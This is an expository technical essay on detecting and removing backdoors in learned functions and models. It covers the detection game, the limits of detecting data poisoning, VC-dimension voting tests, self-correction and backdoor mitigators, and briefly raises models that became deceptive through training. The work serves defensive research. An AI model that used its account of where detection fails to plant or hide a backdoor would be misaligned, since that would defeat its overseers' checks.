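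Now suppose the tester knows that the target outputs whether a number is divisible by $k$, for some $k$ from 2 to 100, but doesn't know which $k$. The attacker may still use any table as the altered function. Any two of these 99 targets differ in at least ten places, so a target with one flipped answer differs from the right table in one place and from every other in at least nine. The tester wins every game by reading the table, working out $k$, and checking whether the suspect input is the one with the flipped answer.

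This tester needed to know what natural targets look like, and nobody has a list of them for a loan classifier or a language model. Weaker knowledge can still help. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a target drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The tester's chance of winning then depends on how well the method handles typical targets, and difficult targets matter little if they are rare.

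Another option is to require that the target come from honest training, as *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* does. According to the summary of its definition in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), an honest training algorithm produces the clean model, and a second algorithm produces the backdoored model and a secret key. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two algorithms' models apart. The attacker does not control the clean model, yet the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues meet this definition, so requiring an honestly trained target is not enough to make static detection feasible.

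A further restriction lets the attacker influence the function only through its training data. Kaneko points out that in the detection game's indefensible cases the attacker chooses the function directly, which someone who can only poison data never does. This difference doesn't make poisoning easy to detect.

Pichler and colleagues study an attacker who replaces a share of the training examples but doesn't otherwise interfere with training. The tester must decide whether this happened. In a version that favors the tester, the tester sees all the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detection method there is a clean distribution and a way of poisoning it against which the method does no better than guessing. This holds even if the poisoned examples must be very different from clean ones, as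 long as some overlap is allowed.

When the number of possible examples is finite, they give a minimum size for the training set. Suppose each example is a 64-bit record, and the total variation distance between the poisoned and clean distributions is at least 0.9. By their formula, a method needs at least two billion training records to err at most 5% of the time against every such attacker. With fewer records, no method can do this, so a successful method has to build in some knowledge of what the attacker is likely to do.

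Kaneko's more hopeful result about recovering trigger rules does not contradict this, because the tester in that work has labelled examples of triggers. Here the tester knows only that the poisoned examples differ from clean ones.

### Other ways to break the symmetry

Choosing the trigger at random is a convenient way to break the symmetry between the two functions, but ARC calls it artificial. It doesn't fit the AI systems that prompted the work, whose triggers would depend on their own reasoning. ARC proposes four other constraints that researchers could study.

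The first option is to require that the target be learned from a dataset. If the attacker may alter a certain fraction of it, this becomes the familiar problem of data poisoning.

Another option is to let the attacker choose the trigger, but only from inputs meeting a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. For example, the input might have to encode a chess position from which White can force a win. The attacker could then no longer use an arbitrary input on which two functions happen to disagree.

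ARC also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power, which is unrealistically unlimited in the detection game. But a limit would have to be tight to make much difference, because an attacker restricted to polynomial time could still carry out the attack that Christiano and colleagues use against general programs.

The last proposal is to show the tester a record of the attacker's computation, much as a developer can observe a model's training. In that same attack, the altered function depends on a secret key, and a tester with the key could easily detect the trigger. ARC concludes from this that people looking for backdoors in trained models should also examine the training data and observe the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

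People who build practical detectors tend to restrict what the trigger can look like. *DeBackdoor* (2025) assumes an attacker who fully controls a model's architecture, parameters and training, and delivers the model as an executable with a few clean samples. This attacker can do nearly everything the attacker in the detection game can, and also chooses the trigger. However, the tester knows the general types of trigger, such as a patch placed on an image, a blended pattern, a filter or a warp. This makes an otherwise impossible search feasible, though still large, as long as attackers keep to the known types.

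### What to settle before choosing a test

The answers to the following questions determine which guarantees apply.

1. Can you run a trusted version of the target on the suspect input? If so, you need no other runtime test, and it doesn't matter who chose the trigger.
2. Will you have a suspect input at all? If you must approve the function in advance, results about the detection game don't cover you.
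3. Who chose the trigger, and did they know the target when they chose it? If an attacker could pick an input that the target already treats specially, use a test that can notice a missing exception as well as an added one.
4. If the attacker picked the trigger freely, what do you know about it? A guarantee that assumes a random trigger says nothing about a password. You will need a list of likely types, and the test will be only as good as the list.
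5. Where did the target come from? For a target from an honest source, an impossibility proof that relies on a specially built target may not apply, but you can exploit this only if you know something about what honest targets look like.
6. What could the altered function have been? Someone who writes code or weights directly can produce functions that someone who only poisons data cannot. The smaller the class, the better your chances.
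7. Which distribution do ordinary inputs come from, and can the attacker influence it? A test proved for uniform inputs may fail on real ones, as the rule of rejecting every 1 does.
8. Does the attacker know your test, and can they change the function after you have installed it? Assume that they know the test. If they can make further changes, they may also be able to disable it.
9. How many false alarms can you handle? Convert the confidence of the test into a number of flagged inputs per day before relying on it.

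## Checking a suspect input by relearning the function

In the detection game, the tester has a suspect input, the function being tested, and as many random examples labelled by that function as they want. If they knew what the target function returns at the suspect input, they could check whether the function being tested returns something else, which would make the input its trigger. The tester can often learn the target's output from the examples, even if an altered function labelled them.

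The 64-bit program from the first section should report whether a number is divisible by 7, but it is wrong at a single number. Suppose the tester knows only that the target function checks divisibility by some whole number from 2 to 100. They run the program on 200 random inputs and look for a divisor that fits all the answers. With probability above 99.99%, only 7 fits. For the suspect input 7,587,485,201,176,637,855, divisibility by 7 gives a 1, but the program returns 0, so the tester rejects the input. The test takes a fraction of a second, whereas finding the trigger by random testing would take 1,750 years at a billion tests a second.

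The test succeeds because 200 random inputs almost certainly miss the trigger, so all their labels are correct, and because the class of possible targets is so simple that 200 correct labels determine the labels of all other inputs.

### VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how simple a class is in this sense. Suppose a program approves loan amounts within some range and refuses all others, and the tester doesn't know the limits of the range. A range can contain both 10,000 and 20,000, only the first, only the second, or neither, so the class can produce all four patterns of answers on this pair. This means that the class *shatters* the pair. It cannot shatter three amounts, because a range that contains the lowest and the highest also contains the one between them. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class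 shatters, which is 2 here.

If each program may also have one exception, an amount at which it gives the opposite answer, $d$ rises only to 4. It can't reach 5 because, with five amounts, the pattern approve, refuse, approve, refuse, approve would need two exceptions. A class can therefore allow a backdoor at any input and still have a low VC dimension.

For classifiers that compute a weighted sum of $k$ numbers and approve if the sum exceeds a threshold, $d$ is $k+1$. For programs of at most $R$ bits, $d$ is at most $R$, because shattering $d$ inputs requires $2^d$ different functions and there are fewer than $2^{R+1}$ such programs.

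On a shattered set, you can't infer anything about the function's value at one input from its values at the others. If the class has a low VC dimension, only small sets can be shattered, and the values on a large random sample nearly always constrain the value at one more input.

### Predicting one answer from the others

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth made this precise in 1994. They described a predictor that takes $m-1$ random examples, labelled by any function in the class, and predicts the function's value at one further random input. It errs with probability at most

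$$\frac{d}{m}$$

whatever the distribution and whichever function in the class supplied the labels. The method works as follows.

The predictor lists every pattern of answers that the class can produce on the $m$ inputs, which are the $m-1$ examples and the further input. The *one-inclusion graph* has these patterns as its points, with a line between any two that differ at exactly one input. If the known labels don't determine the last answer, exactly two patterns fit them, and a line joins these two. The predictor puts an arrow on every line in advance and answers according to the pattern that the arrow on this line points to.

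For functions that return 0 below some threshold and 1 from there on, the possible patterns on three increasing inputs are 000, 001, 011 and 111. Suppose the arrows run from left to right in this list and the true pattern is 001. If the middle input is unknown, both 001 and 011 fit, and the arrow points to 011, so the prediction is wrong. If either of the other inputs is unknown, the prediction is right. The predictor therefore errs at one of the three inputs, and $d$ is 1 for this class.

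In general, the predictor errs only at inputs where an arrow leads away from the true pattern. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the main step of the proof, that one can always place the arrows so that at most $d$ leave any pattern. The rest follows from a symmetry argument, which *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022) states in general form. All $m$ inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the unknown one. At most $d$ of them would cause an error, so the predictor errs with probability at most $d/m$. According to *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001), no predictor can guarantee a noticeably lower rate when $m$ is large.

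### The voting test

A tester who relearns the function only once needs a sample large enough to give a good predictor but small enough that it probably contains no inputs that the altered function labels wrongly. With $m-1$ examples, the chance of losing the detection game is at most about $d/m + m\varepsilon/2$. The best choice of $m$ lowers this bound to $\sqrt{2d\varepsilon}$, which is 4.5% if $d$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$.

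Christiano and colleagues get a better result by relearning many times and taking a vote:

1. Let $m$ be the smallest whole number greater than $1/(5\varepsilon)$, and draw $m-1$ examples labelled by the function at hand.
2. Predict the value at the suspect input from these examples alone.
3. Repeat with fresh examples until there are $r$ predictions.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions contradict the function's own answer at the suspect input, and accept otherwise.

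The voting argument comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* by Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), which refined earlier work on splitting data and voting. In that paper, an attacker replaces a fraction η of the training data to cause a mistake at one particular input. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) makes explicit that the attacker doesn't choose this input. It is drawn at random, like the trigger in the detection game.

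Hanneke and colleagues split the data into blocks of about $1/(7\eta)$ examples, train a predictor on each block, and take the majority answer. The attacker can spoil no more than about one block in seven. The majority answer has error at most $42\eta d$, and when $\eta d/32$ is at most 1%, no learner can guarantee an error below $\eta d/32$. In the detection game, the wrong labels fall into the samples by chance instead of where an attacker puts them. The tester can also keep drawing new samples, so the size of a training set doesn't limit the number of votes.

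### Why the vote works

Suppose the coin selects the target. All labels are then correct, and each prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$, so the expected share of wrong predictions is at most $d/m$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches $t$ times its average with probability at most $1/t$. The chance that more than half the predictions are wrong is therefore at most $2d/m$.

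Suppose the coin selects the altered function with its trigger. A prediction can fail because its sample contains an input at which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. This happens with probability at most $(m-1)\varepsilon$, which the choice of $m$ keeps to $1/5$ or less, and the proof counts every such prediction as wrong. The predictor can also err when all its labels agree with the target. The attacker fixed the target before the trigger was drawn at random, so for a predictor trained on the target's labels the trigger is like any other random input, and the probability of an error is again at most $d/m$.

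The vote can go wrong only if at least a quarter of the predictions come from samples containing a disagreement, or at least a quarter are errors by the predictor. By Markov's inequality, the chance of the second is at most $4d/m$. More votes don't reduce it, because they all concern the same suspect input. If that input is a difficult one, such as an amount at the edge of the approved range, most of the predictions may be wrong together.

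Disagreements in the samples are easier to control, because the samples are independent. Each contains a disagreement with probability at most $1/5$, so a share of $1/4$ or more becomes very unlikely as the number of votes grows. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance by

$$e^{-2\left(\frac14-\frac15\right)^2 r} = e^{-r/200}$$

Since the coin is fair, the tester wins with probability at least

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{2d}{m}\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{4d}{m}-e^{-r/200}\right) \;=\; 1-\tfrac{3d}{m}-\tfrac12 e^{-r/200}$$

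Because $m > 1/(5\varepsilon)$, the term $3d/m$ is less than $15d\varepsilon$, so with enough votes the tester wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$. This is the positive half of Theorem 4.1, Christiano and colleagues' central result for testers with unlimited computing time.

### A loan classifier with 99 numbers

Suppose that a bank wants a classifier that approves an application if a weighted sum of 99 numbers exceeds a threshold, so $d$ is 100, and that ε is $10^{-5}$. Each prediction then uses 20,000 examples, and a prediction made from correct labels is wrong at most 0.5% of the time. With 1,400 votes, $e^{-r/200}$ is 0.0009. The tester wins at least 98.45% of games, and more votes could raise that guarantee to at most 98.5%.

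The test may wrongly flag up to 1% of ordinary applications, or up to 10,000 a day for a lender that handles a million a day. It may also miss a trigger up to 2.1% of the time.

The 1,400 votes use 28 million examples, far more than the 300,000 random tests needed for a 95% chance of hitting a disagreement. If the bank has an altered function with the full disagreement rate, the tester will meet about 280 disagreements but cannot recognise any of them without a reference copy.

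Training one predictor on all 28 million examples would therefore be a mistake. If the trigger accounts for the whole disagreement rate, it would appear about 280 times with the same wrong label. A learner able to represent exceptions would learn this one and repeat the altered function's answer at the trigger, so the tester would have no reason to reject. When the tester splits the examples into 1,400 samples, about 254 of them contain a disagreement, and the predictors trained on the other 1,146 can outvote the rest. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound here, since 350 samples with a disagreement would be almost seven standard deviations above the expected number.

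### Rarer triggers make the test more reliable

The section on random testing showed that $m$ samples labelled by the target and $m$ samples labelled by the altered function differ by at most $m\varepsilon$ in total variation distance. This bound makes the trigger hard to find, but it helps a tester who relearns the function. If the altered function's labels are almost the same as the target's, a learner that uses them will end up with something close to the target.

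As ε falls, search therefore gets harder and relearning gets more reliable. The table gives the figures for $d = 100$. The last column is an upper bound on any tester's performance against the best attacker.

| Disagreement rate ε | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting a disagreement | Voting test wins at least | No test can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | no useful guarantee | 95% |
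| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 99.99985% | 99.999995% |

The tester needs larger samples, up to $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples per vote, to get the full benefit of a smaller ε. But keeping the same reliability doesn't require more examples when the trigger is rarer. At a disagreement rate of $10^{-9}$, a single sample of 20,000 almost never contains a disagreement, so relearning once is enough, and the tester loses at most about 0.5% of games. The divisibility test at the start of this section could likewise use 200 examples and a single prediction.

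The ceiling in the last column comes from the negative half of Theorem 4.1. It generalises the attack with a hundred coin tosses from the previous section. The attacker takes a set of $d$ inputs that the class shatters, gives $d-1$ of them probability ε each, and gives the remaining probability to the last one. Coin tosses again set the target's answers on the rare inputs, so the tester can only guess whenever the suspect input is one of them. This happens with probability $(d-1)\varepsilon$, and the attacker therefore holds every tester to at most

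$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right)$$

If $(d-1)\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, the attacker spreads the probability evenly over the $d-1$ inputs, and no tester can do better than a coin toss.

Together, the two halves show that the best possible tester's failure rate is within a constant factor of $d\varepsilon$. In the loan example, that rate is between 0.05% and 1.5%. The theorem gives little information about intermediate values of $d\varepsilon$, because the voting test's guarantee is better than guessing only if $d\varepsilon$ is below $1/30$, while the attacker can force a tie only if it is about 1 or more.

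### Running time

Theorem 4.1 puts no limit on computing time, and the Haussler–Littlestone–Warmuth predictor takes exponential time because it has to find a suitable set of arrows for a graph with one node for each pattern. With 20,001 inputs and a VC dimension of 100, there can be around $10^{272}$ patterns.

For many classes, a much faster learner works. Hanneke and colleagues cite a classical result that a support vector machine, a standard method for fitting weighted-sum classifiers, has the same guaranteed error rate of $d/m$ for those classifiers. The bank could run the test by training 1,400 support vector machines on 20,000 applications each, probably within hours on an ordinary computer. It could also keep the trained classifiers and use their vote to classify each new application, as long as the attacker cannot see them and adjust the function.

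Theorists usually describe fast learning in terms of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives two numbers, $\tilde\varepsilon$ and $\tilde\delta$, and random examples labelled by an unknown function $f$ in the class. For every $f$ in the class and every distribution of inputs, it must, with probability at least $1-\tilde\delta$, produce a rule that disagrees with $f$ on at most a share $\tilde\varepsilon$ of inputs, measured under the distribution that the examples came from. The class is *efficiently PAC learnable* if some learner does this in time polynomial in the input length $n$, $1/\tilde\varepsilon$ and $1/\tilde\delta$. The rule doesn't have to belong to the class, but it must be quick to evaluate.

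Christiano and colleagues define *efficiently defendable* in a similar way. For any permitted failure rate δ, some test must win with probability at least $1-\delta$ and run in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$, provided that ε is less than one over some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Without this restriction on the attacker, Theorem 4.1 would make the definition impossible to meet except in trivial cases.

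Their Corollary 5.2 states that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof runs the voting test with the PAC learner as the predictor. With both $\tilde\varepsilon$ and $\tilde\delta$ set to $\delta/12$, the prediction is wrong with probability at most $\delta/6$, which replaces $d/m$ in the calculation above. The predictor's errors then add at most $\delta/2$ to the tester's failure rate. With slightly more than $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes, disagreements in the samples add less than another $\delta/2$. A permitted failure rate of 1% requires 922 votes.

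The tester should draw only as many examples per vote as the learner needs, so that the running time stays polynomial even when the trigger is extremely rare. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-64}$, drawing the full $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples would mean more than $10^{18}$ per vote. A fast learner is enough to make the test fast, but it isn't always necessary, since the test for decision trees mentioned earlier involves no learning.

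### Averaging over nearby functions

The voting test uses the function at hand only to label examples. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a test that keeps the function and compares it with its neighbours. The tester starts with a prior $P$ over the functions in the class and gives each function $h$ the weight

$$Q(h) \;\propto\; P(h)\,e^{-m\,|h-f'|}$$

Here $f'$ is the given function, $|h-f'|$ is the probability that $h$ and $f'$ disagree on a random input from $D$, and $m$ sets how quickly the weight of $h$ falls as that probability rises. The tester draws one function according to these weights and rejects if the drawn function disagrees with $f'$ at the suspect input. The distribution is called a Boltzmann posterior because physicists use the same formula for the energies of particles.

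For example, take 100,000 equally likely inputs, and let the class consist of the target and the 100,000 functions that differ from it at one input. All have the same prior weight, and $m$ is 100,000. Suppose the tester receives an altered function. That function has a relative weight of 1, the target has $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, and each of the other 99,999 altered functions has $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. The weights of those 99,999 functions add up to about 13,500, so the random draw returns the received function only about once in 13,500 times. Otherwise, it returns a function that gives the target's answer at the trigger, and the tester correctly rejects.

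The attacker cannot easily avoid having so many neighbours. The attack needs an altered function for whichever trigger comes up, so the class has to contain one for nearly every possible trigger.

The general proof compares the weights around $f$ with those around $f^*$. The two functions are at most ε apart, so replacing one with the other changes the exponential factor for any $h$ by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 can contribute the same factor again. An error at the trigger is therefore at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would be with weights centred on the target, and the attacker's knowledge of the trigger cannot make it any worse. With $m = 1/\varepsilon$, this factor is about 7.4. For a suitable prior, the tester's chance of losing is of the order of

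$$d\varepsilon \,\ln\frac{1}{d\varepsilon}$$

This is worse than the voting test by a logarithmic factor, which is 6.9 when $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001. Christiano and colleagues show that the factor is unavoidable in this type of analysis. They explain that the weights never fully settle on the target, much as if a fixed share of the examples had random labels.

If the target is drawn at random from the prior, the guarantee holds for any prior. To protect against the worst target in the class, the tester needs a specially chosen prior, such as one that makes the answers on $m$ random inputs as unpredictable as possible.

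In return, the tester draws a single function instead of relearning hundreds of times. Drawing exactly according to these weights is impractical for a large class, but Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating the draw by making small random changes to the parameters of the function the tester already has. For a neural network, this would avoid training from scratch. They hope this will work but report no experiments.

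### When relearning fails

The guarantee is useful only if $d\varepsilon$ is small, and $d$ is very large for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that $d$ grows roughly as $WL\log W$ for the most common type of network, where $W$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of layers. Ignoring constant factors, a network with a million weights in ten layers has a VC dimension of around $10^8$. The 98.5% guarantee in the loan example would then require a disagreement rate of about $10^{-11}$ or less and tens of billions of examples per vote.

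Networks often learn from far fewer examples than this, because the VC dimension describes the worst target and distribution. A tester can measure how well relearning works in a given case by comparing the relearned function with the original on fresh inputs. If the two disagree on 0.1% of inputs, and the trigger is too rare to have affected the training sample, a single relearning will lose at most about 0.1% of games. If they disagree on 3%, the test will flag 3% of ordinary inputs, which may be too many for the test to be useful.

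The tester must also assume a value for ε, because examples labelled by the function at hand contain no information about how often it is wrong. If the trigger appears more often than the tester assumed, most samples may contain it, and the vote will then confirm the altered answer. If the function at hand matched trusted answers from the target on 300,000 random inputs, that would support the assumption that ε is at most $10^{-5}$. But a tester with that many trusted answers can train a predictor on them directly and doesn't need the vote.

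Another danger is assuming the wrong class. The proof of the positive half relies on the target belonging to the class, but not on the altered function belonging to it. The tester can therefore choose a class that covers only plausible targets, even if the attacker can write any program. The divisibility example depends on this, because a program that is wrong at one number doesn't test divisibility by anything and so falls outside the class.

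If the target lies outside the class, the relearned function will be wrong wherever the target differs from the closest rule in the class. Suppose the bank's honest classifier isn't quite a weighted sum, and the best weighted sum disagrees with it on 3% of applications. The test is then likely to flag many of those applications every day. Hanneke and colleagues study the same difficulty for poisoned training data. They find that voting keeps the error within a constant multiple of this unavoidable mismatch, plus a term proportional to $\eta d$. They also prove that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to have an error of at least about twice the mismatch.

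Even with the right class, the test cannot distinguish a planted exception from a legitimate one. The payment program from the previous section will look altered when tested on the stolen card, unless the card is common enough to appear in most of the samples. If a thief has changed the program to refuse a different number instead, the relearned function will accept the stolen card too, and the tester will not notice the change. Christiano and colleagues also have doubts about using relearning against a model that became deceptive through ordinary training, since similar training might produce the same behaviour again.

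The most common obstacle is the lack of an efficient learner. With unlimited computing time, a tester could protect even very general programs. In the 64-bit example, if the target could be any program of up to a million bits, $d$ would be at most a million and $15d\varepsilon$ would be less than $10^{-12}$, so the voting test would almost never fail. But nobody knows how to learn such programs from examples in a reasonable time, and there is good reason to think it can't be done. Even a fast PAC learner for polynomial-size logical formulas would break the cryptographic assumption that cube roots modulo a large composite number are hard to compute.

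## Checking a suspect input by querying related inputs

Relearning needs a fast learner and enough examples to determine the whole target. A tester who can choose queries and knows something about the target's algebraic structure can sometimes check a suspect input with far less, because the function's values at two or three other inputs may determine the target's value at the suspect one.

### Functions that cannot differ rarely

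A *linear function over bits* returns 1 if the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd, and 0 otherwise. Any two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, because there is always a bit that one function depends on and the other doesn't. Flipping that bit changes only one of the two outputs, so if the functions agreed before the flip, they disagree after it, and vice versa. Pairing each input with its flipped version therefore gives one agreement and one disagreement in every pair.

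Polynomials have a similar property. Let $q$ be a prime and do all arithmetic with remainders modulo $q$, so that the numbers from 0 to $q-1$ form what algebraists call a field of size $q$. The degree of a polynomial is the highest total power in any of its terms, so $x^2y + 3x$ has degree 3. According to the Schwartz–Zippel bound, two different polynomials of degree at most $k$, with $k$ less than $q$, agree on at most a share

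$$\frac{k}{q}$$

of all inputs. With one variable, this holds because the difference of the two polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $k$ and therefore has at most $k$ zeros. With several variables, let $h$ be the difference, $j$ its degree, and $h_j$ the sum of its terms of degree $j$. Choose a direction $v$ with $h_j(v) \neq 0$ and divide the input space into parallel lines $x + tv$. On each line, $h$ is a polynomial in $t$ whose leading coefficient is $h_j(v)$, so it has at most $j$ zeros among the line's $q$ points.

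If both the target and the altered function must belong to one of these classes, a few random tests against trusted answers will answer the static question. For linear functions, the probability that 20 tests all miss the difference is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. For polynomials of degree 3 modulo 101, the probability is slightly lower with only four tests.

An attacker can avoid this by using a program that is not linear, such as one that computes a linear function correctly except at one input. Random tests are as unlikely as ever to find that input. But the program still determines the target function as long as ε is below 1/4. Two different linear functions that each disagreed with the program on less than a quarter of inputs would disagree with each other on less than half, which is impossible. The tester then needs only the target's value at the suspect input.

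### Correcting one answer with two queries

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 how to get this value, a technique known as *self-correction*. Let $+$ stand for adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that any string added to itself gives zero. A linear function satisfies $f(u+v) = f(u) + f(v)$. The tester draws a random string $r$ and computes

$$f^*(x^* + r) + f^*(r)$$

If the altered function agrees with the target at both inputs, the result is $f(x^*) + f(r) + f(r)$, which is $f(x^*)$.

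Suppose ε is measured under the uniform distribution. The string $r$ is uniformly distributed, and so is $x^* + r$, because adding a fixed string only rearranges the inputs. Each query therefore returns a wrong answer with probability ε. By the union bound, the result is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, even though the two queries depend on each other.

Suppose the target adds the first, third and fourth bits of a 4-bit input modulo 2, and the trigger is 1011. At the trigger, the target returns $1+1+1 = 1$, but the altered function returns 0. If the tester draws $r = 0110$, it queries 0110, which gives 1, and 1011 + 0110 = 1101, which gives 0. These answers sum to 1, which differs from the altered function's answer of 0 at the trigger, so the tester rejects.

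The calculation fails for only two of the 16 possible strings, 0000 and 1011, because in both cases one of the two queries is the trigger itself. The error is therefore 2/16, exactly $2\varepsilon$. A majority vote over three independent draws lowers it from 12.5% to 4.3%, and five draws lower it to 1.6%. (A tester who skips these two strings would make no errors at all here, but that only works if the trigger is the only wrong answer.)

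If the altered function is wrong on only one 64-bit input, a check that uses two queries has an error probability of $2^{-63}$, or about $10^{-19}$. Even if the function is wrong on 1% of all inputs, nine draws bring the error probability below one in a million.

The attacker gains nothing by choosing the trigger, since the tester draws $r$ after the attacker has finished and the bound holds for every $x^*$. The choice would help only if the class contained two nearly identical functions, and no two linear functions are nearly identical. But the test relies on the program being a fixed function, because a program that stores earlier queries could detect the test and adapt its answers.

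The voting test would work poorly here if wrong answers were common. Each vote needs at least 5,000 examples to learn a linear function of 5,000 bits, and if 1% of answers are wrong, the probability that all 5,000 are correct is $1.5 \times 10^{-22}$. Cryptographers widely believe that learning such functions from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, but it is easy for a tester who can choose the queries.

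### Polynomials and random lines

For a polynomial of degree $k$ modulo $q$, the tester draws a random direction $v$ and queries the $k+1$ points $x^* + v,\ x^* + 2v,\ \ldots,\ x^* + (k+1)v$. Along this line, the target is a polynomial in one variable of degree at most $k$, so $k+1$ correct values determine it. Extending it back to the suspect input gives

$$f(x^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{k+1} (-1)^{t+1}\binom{k+1}{t}\, f(x^* + tv)$$

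Each point is uniformly distributed, provided that $q$ exceeds $k+1$, so the result is wrong with probability at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$.

For example, the target $xy + 3x$ modulo 101 has the value 52 at the suspect input $(4, 10)$. If the random direction is $(1, 2)$, the tester queries $(5, 12)$, $(6, 14)$ and $(7, 16)$ and receives 75, 1 and 32. The formula gives $3 \cdot 75 - 3 \cdot 1 + 32 = 254$, which is 52 modulo 101. The advantage over relearning the polynomial grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in 99 variables has up to 171,700 coefficients, but correcting one answer takes four queries.

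Both methods are *random self-reductions*, which compute the answer at any chosen input from answers at random inputs, each distributed like an ordinary input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program $P$ for adding and subtracting modulo $n$ that is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the tester draws a random $u$, has $P$ compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has $P$ add the two results. This works well against errors scattered at random, but not against an attacker, because the first calculation always includes $x$. An attacker who wants to corrupt sums starting with a particular $x$ can make $P$ wrong on all $n$ of them, a negligible share of the program's inputs. A defence against attackers needs every query to be random over the whole input space.

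### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turn self-correction into a general defence for machine-learning models. Their *mitigator* can query the delivered function and draw labelled examples from the true population. A *global* mitigator produces an entire clean function, while a *local* one produces only the answer for a single given input. A trivial mitigator would ignore the delivered function and train a new one, so a useful mitigator must use fewer resources than training a new function would.

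Their definition of security, which doesn't mention triggers, requires each population to have an ideal distribution over accurate functions, fixed independently of the function the attacker delivers. If the delivered function is sufficiently accurate, the mitigator's output must be accurate and must have almost exactly this ideal distribution. In the strongest version, the total variation distance between the output's distribution and the ideal one is negligible, so an attacker who chooses among accurate functions has practically no influence on the result.

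The mitigator follows the same procedure for clean and altered functions without determining which it has, so it can work against backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The authors compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their global mitigator works for functions of $n$ bits with uniformly distributed inputs. If we write answers as $+1$ and $-1$, every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of linear functions. The target must be close to a *Fourier-heavy* function, one in which every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. The procedure has two steps:

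1. Query the delivered function to find the linear functions that have large weights in it. A known method, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, does this quickly.
2. Discard the delivered function and estimate the weights afresh from trusted labelled examples.

If any sufficiently accurate delivered function replaces the Fourier-heavy function, each weight changes by at most $\tau/3$. Weights that were nonzero therefore stay above $2\tau/3$ and weights that were zero stay below $\tau/3$, so the first step returns the same list whichever such function the attacker delivered. The second step uses only the list and honest data.

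This covers decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, which researchers conjecture nobody can learn from random examples in polynomial time. The mitigator runs in polynomial time, but the delivered function must be very accurate. With 1,024-bit inputs and trees of depth 10, τ is 2/1024, and the function can be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million.

### Weighted sums and polynomials with real inputs

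The local mitigators work on functions of $n$ real numbers, such as a credit score that is a weighted sum of an applicant's figures. Two-query correction fails here because the inputs come from a bounded region. If $r$ is a random point in the region, $x^* - r$ may lie outside it, and its distribution depends on $x^*$.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead draw a random point $x$ and then a second point $x'$ on the line segment that runs from $x^*$ through $x$ to the region's boundary. Choosing $x'$ evenly along the segment would be a mistake. In a ball centred on $x^*$, it would put half of all second points within half the radius, where only $2^{-n}$ of the volume lies. They draw the distance from $x^*$ with a density proportional to its $(n-1)$th power, and this makes $x'$ uniform over the region, just like $x$. If the two distances from $x^*$ are $r$ and $r'$, the straight line through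 the two answers reaches $x^*$ at

$$(1-\lambda) f^*(x) + \lambda f^*(x'), \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{r - r'}$$

The mitigator repeats this many times, discards pairs with $|\lambda|$ above $4n$, and takes the median. For polynomials of degree $k$, it uses $k+1$ points on a line instead of two.

The resource requirements are as follows, where Δ is the error the tester can tolerate in the final answer and $s$ sets the number of repetitions. The failure probability falls exponentially in $s$.

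| Target close to | Queries per answer | Trusted labels | Accuracy required of the delivered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of $n$ numbers | at most $640s$ | none | within $\Delta/(20n)$ on 99% of inputs |
| Polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ numbers | $s(k+1)$ | none | within $\Delta/\left(4(80nk^2)^k\right)$ on all but a share $1/(20k)$ of inputs |

The required accuracy depends on $n$, although the number of queries does not. In high dimensions, random points tend to lie far from $x^*$ and at similar distances from it, so a small error in their values becomes a large error at $x^*$. For a weighted sum of 99 numbers, the delivered function must usually be correct to within 0.0005 points for the score to be correct to within one point. For a polynomial of degree 2 in ten numbers, the allowed error in the delivered function is 41 million times smaller than the allowed error in the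 score. A lender with about a hundred nearly noiseless trusted labels could fit the weighted sum directly, so this mitigator is most useful if $n$ is very large or trusted labels are scarce.

A second mitigator for weighted sums uses trusted labels to remove any systematic bias the attacker introduced, and its error grows more slowly with $n$. But the guarantee is asymptotic, and even with a million labelled examples, the paper's bound on the probability of failure is above 1.

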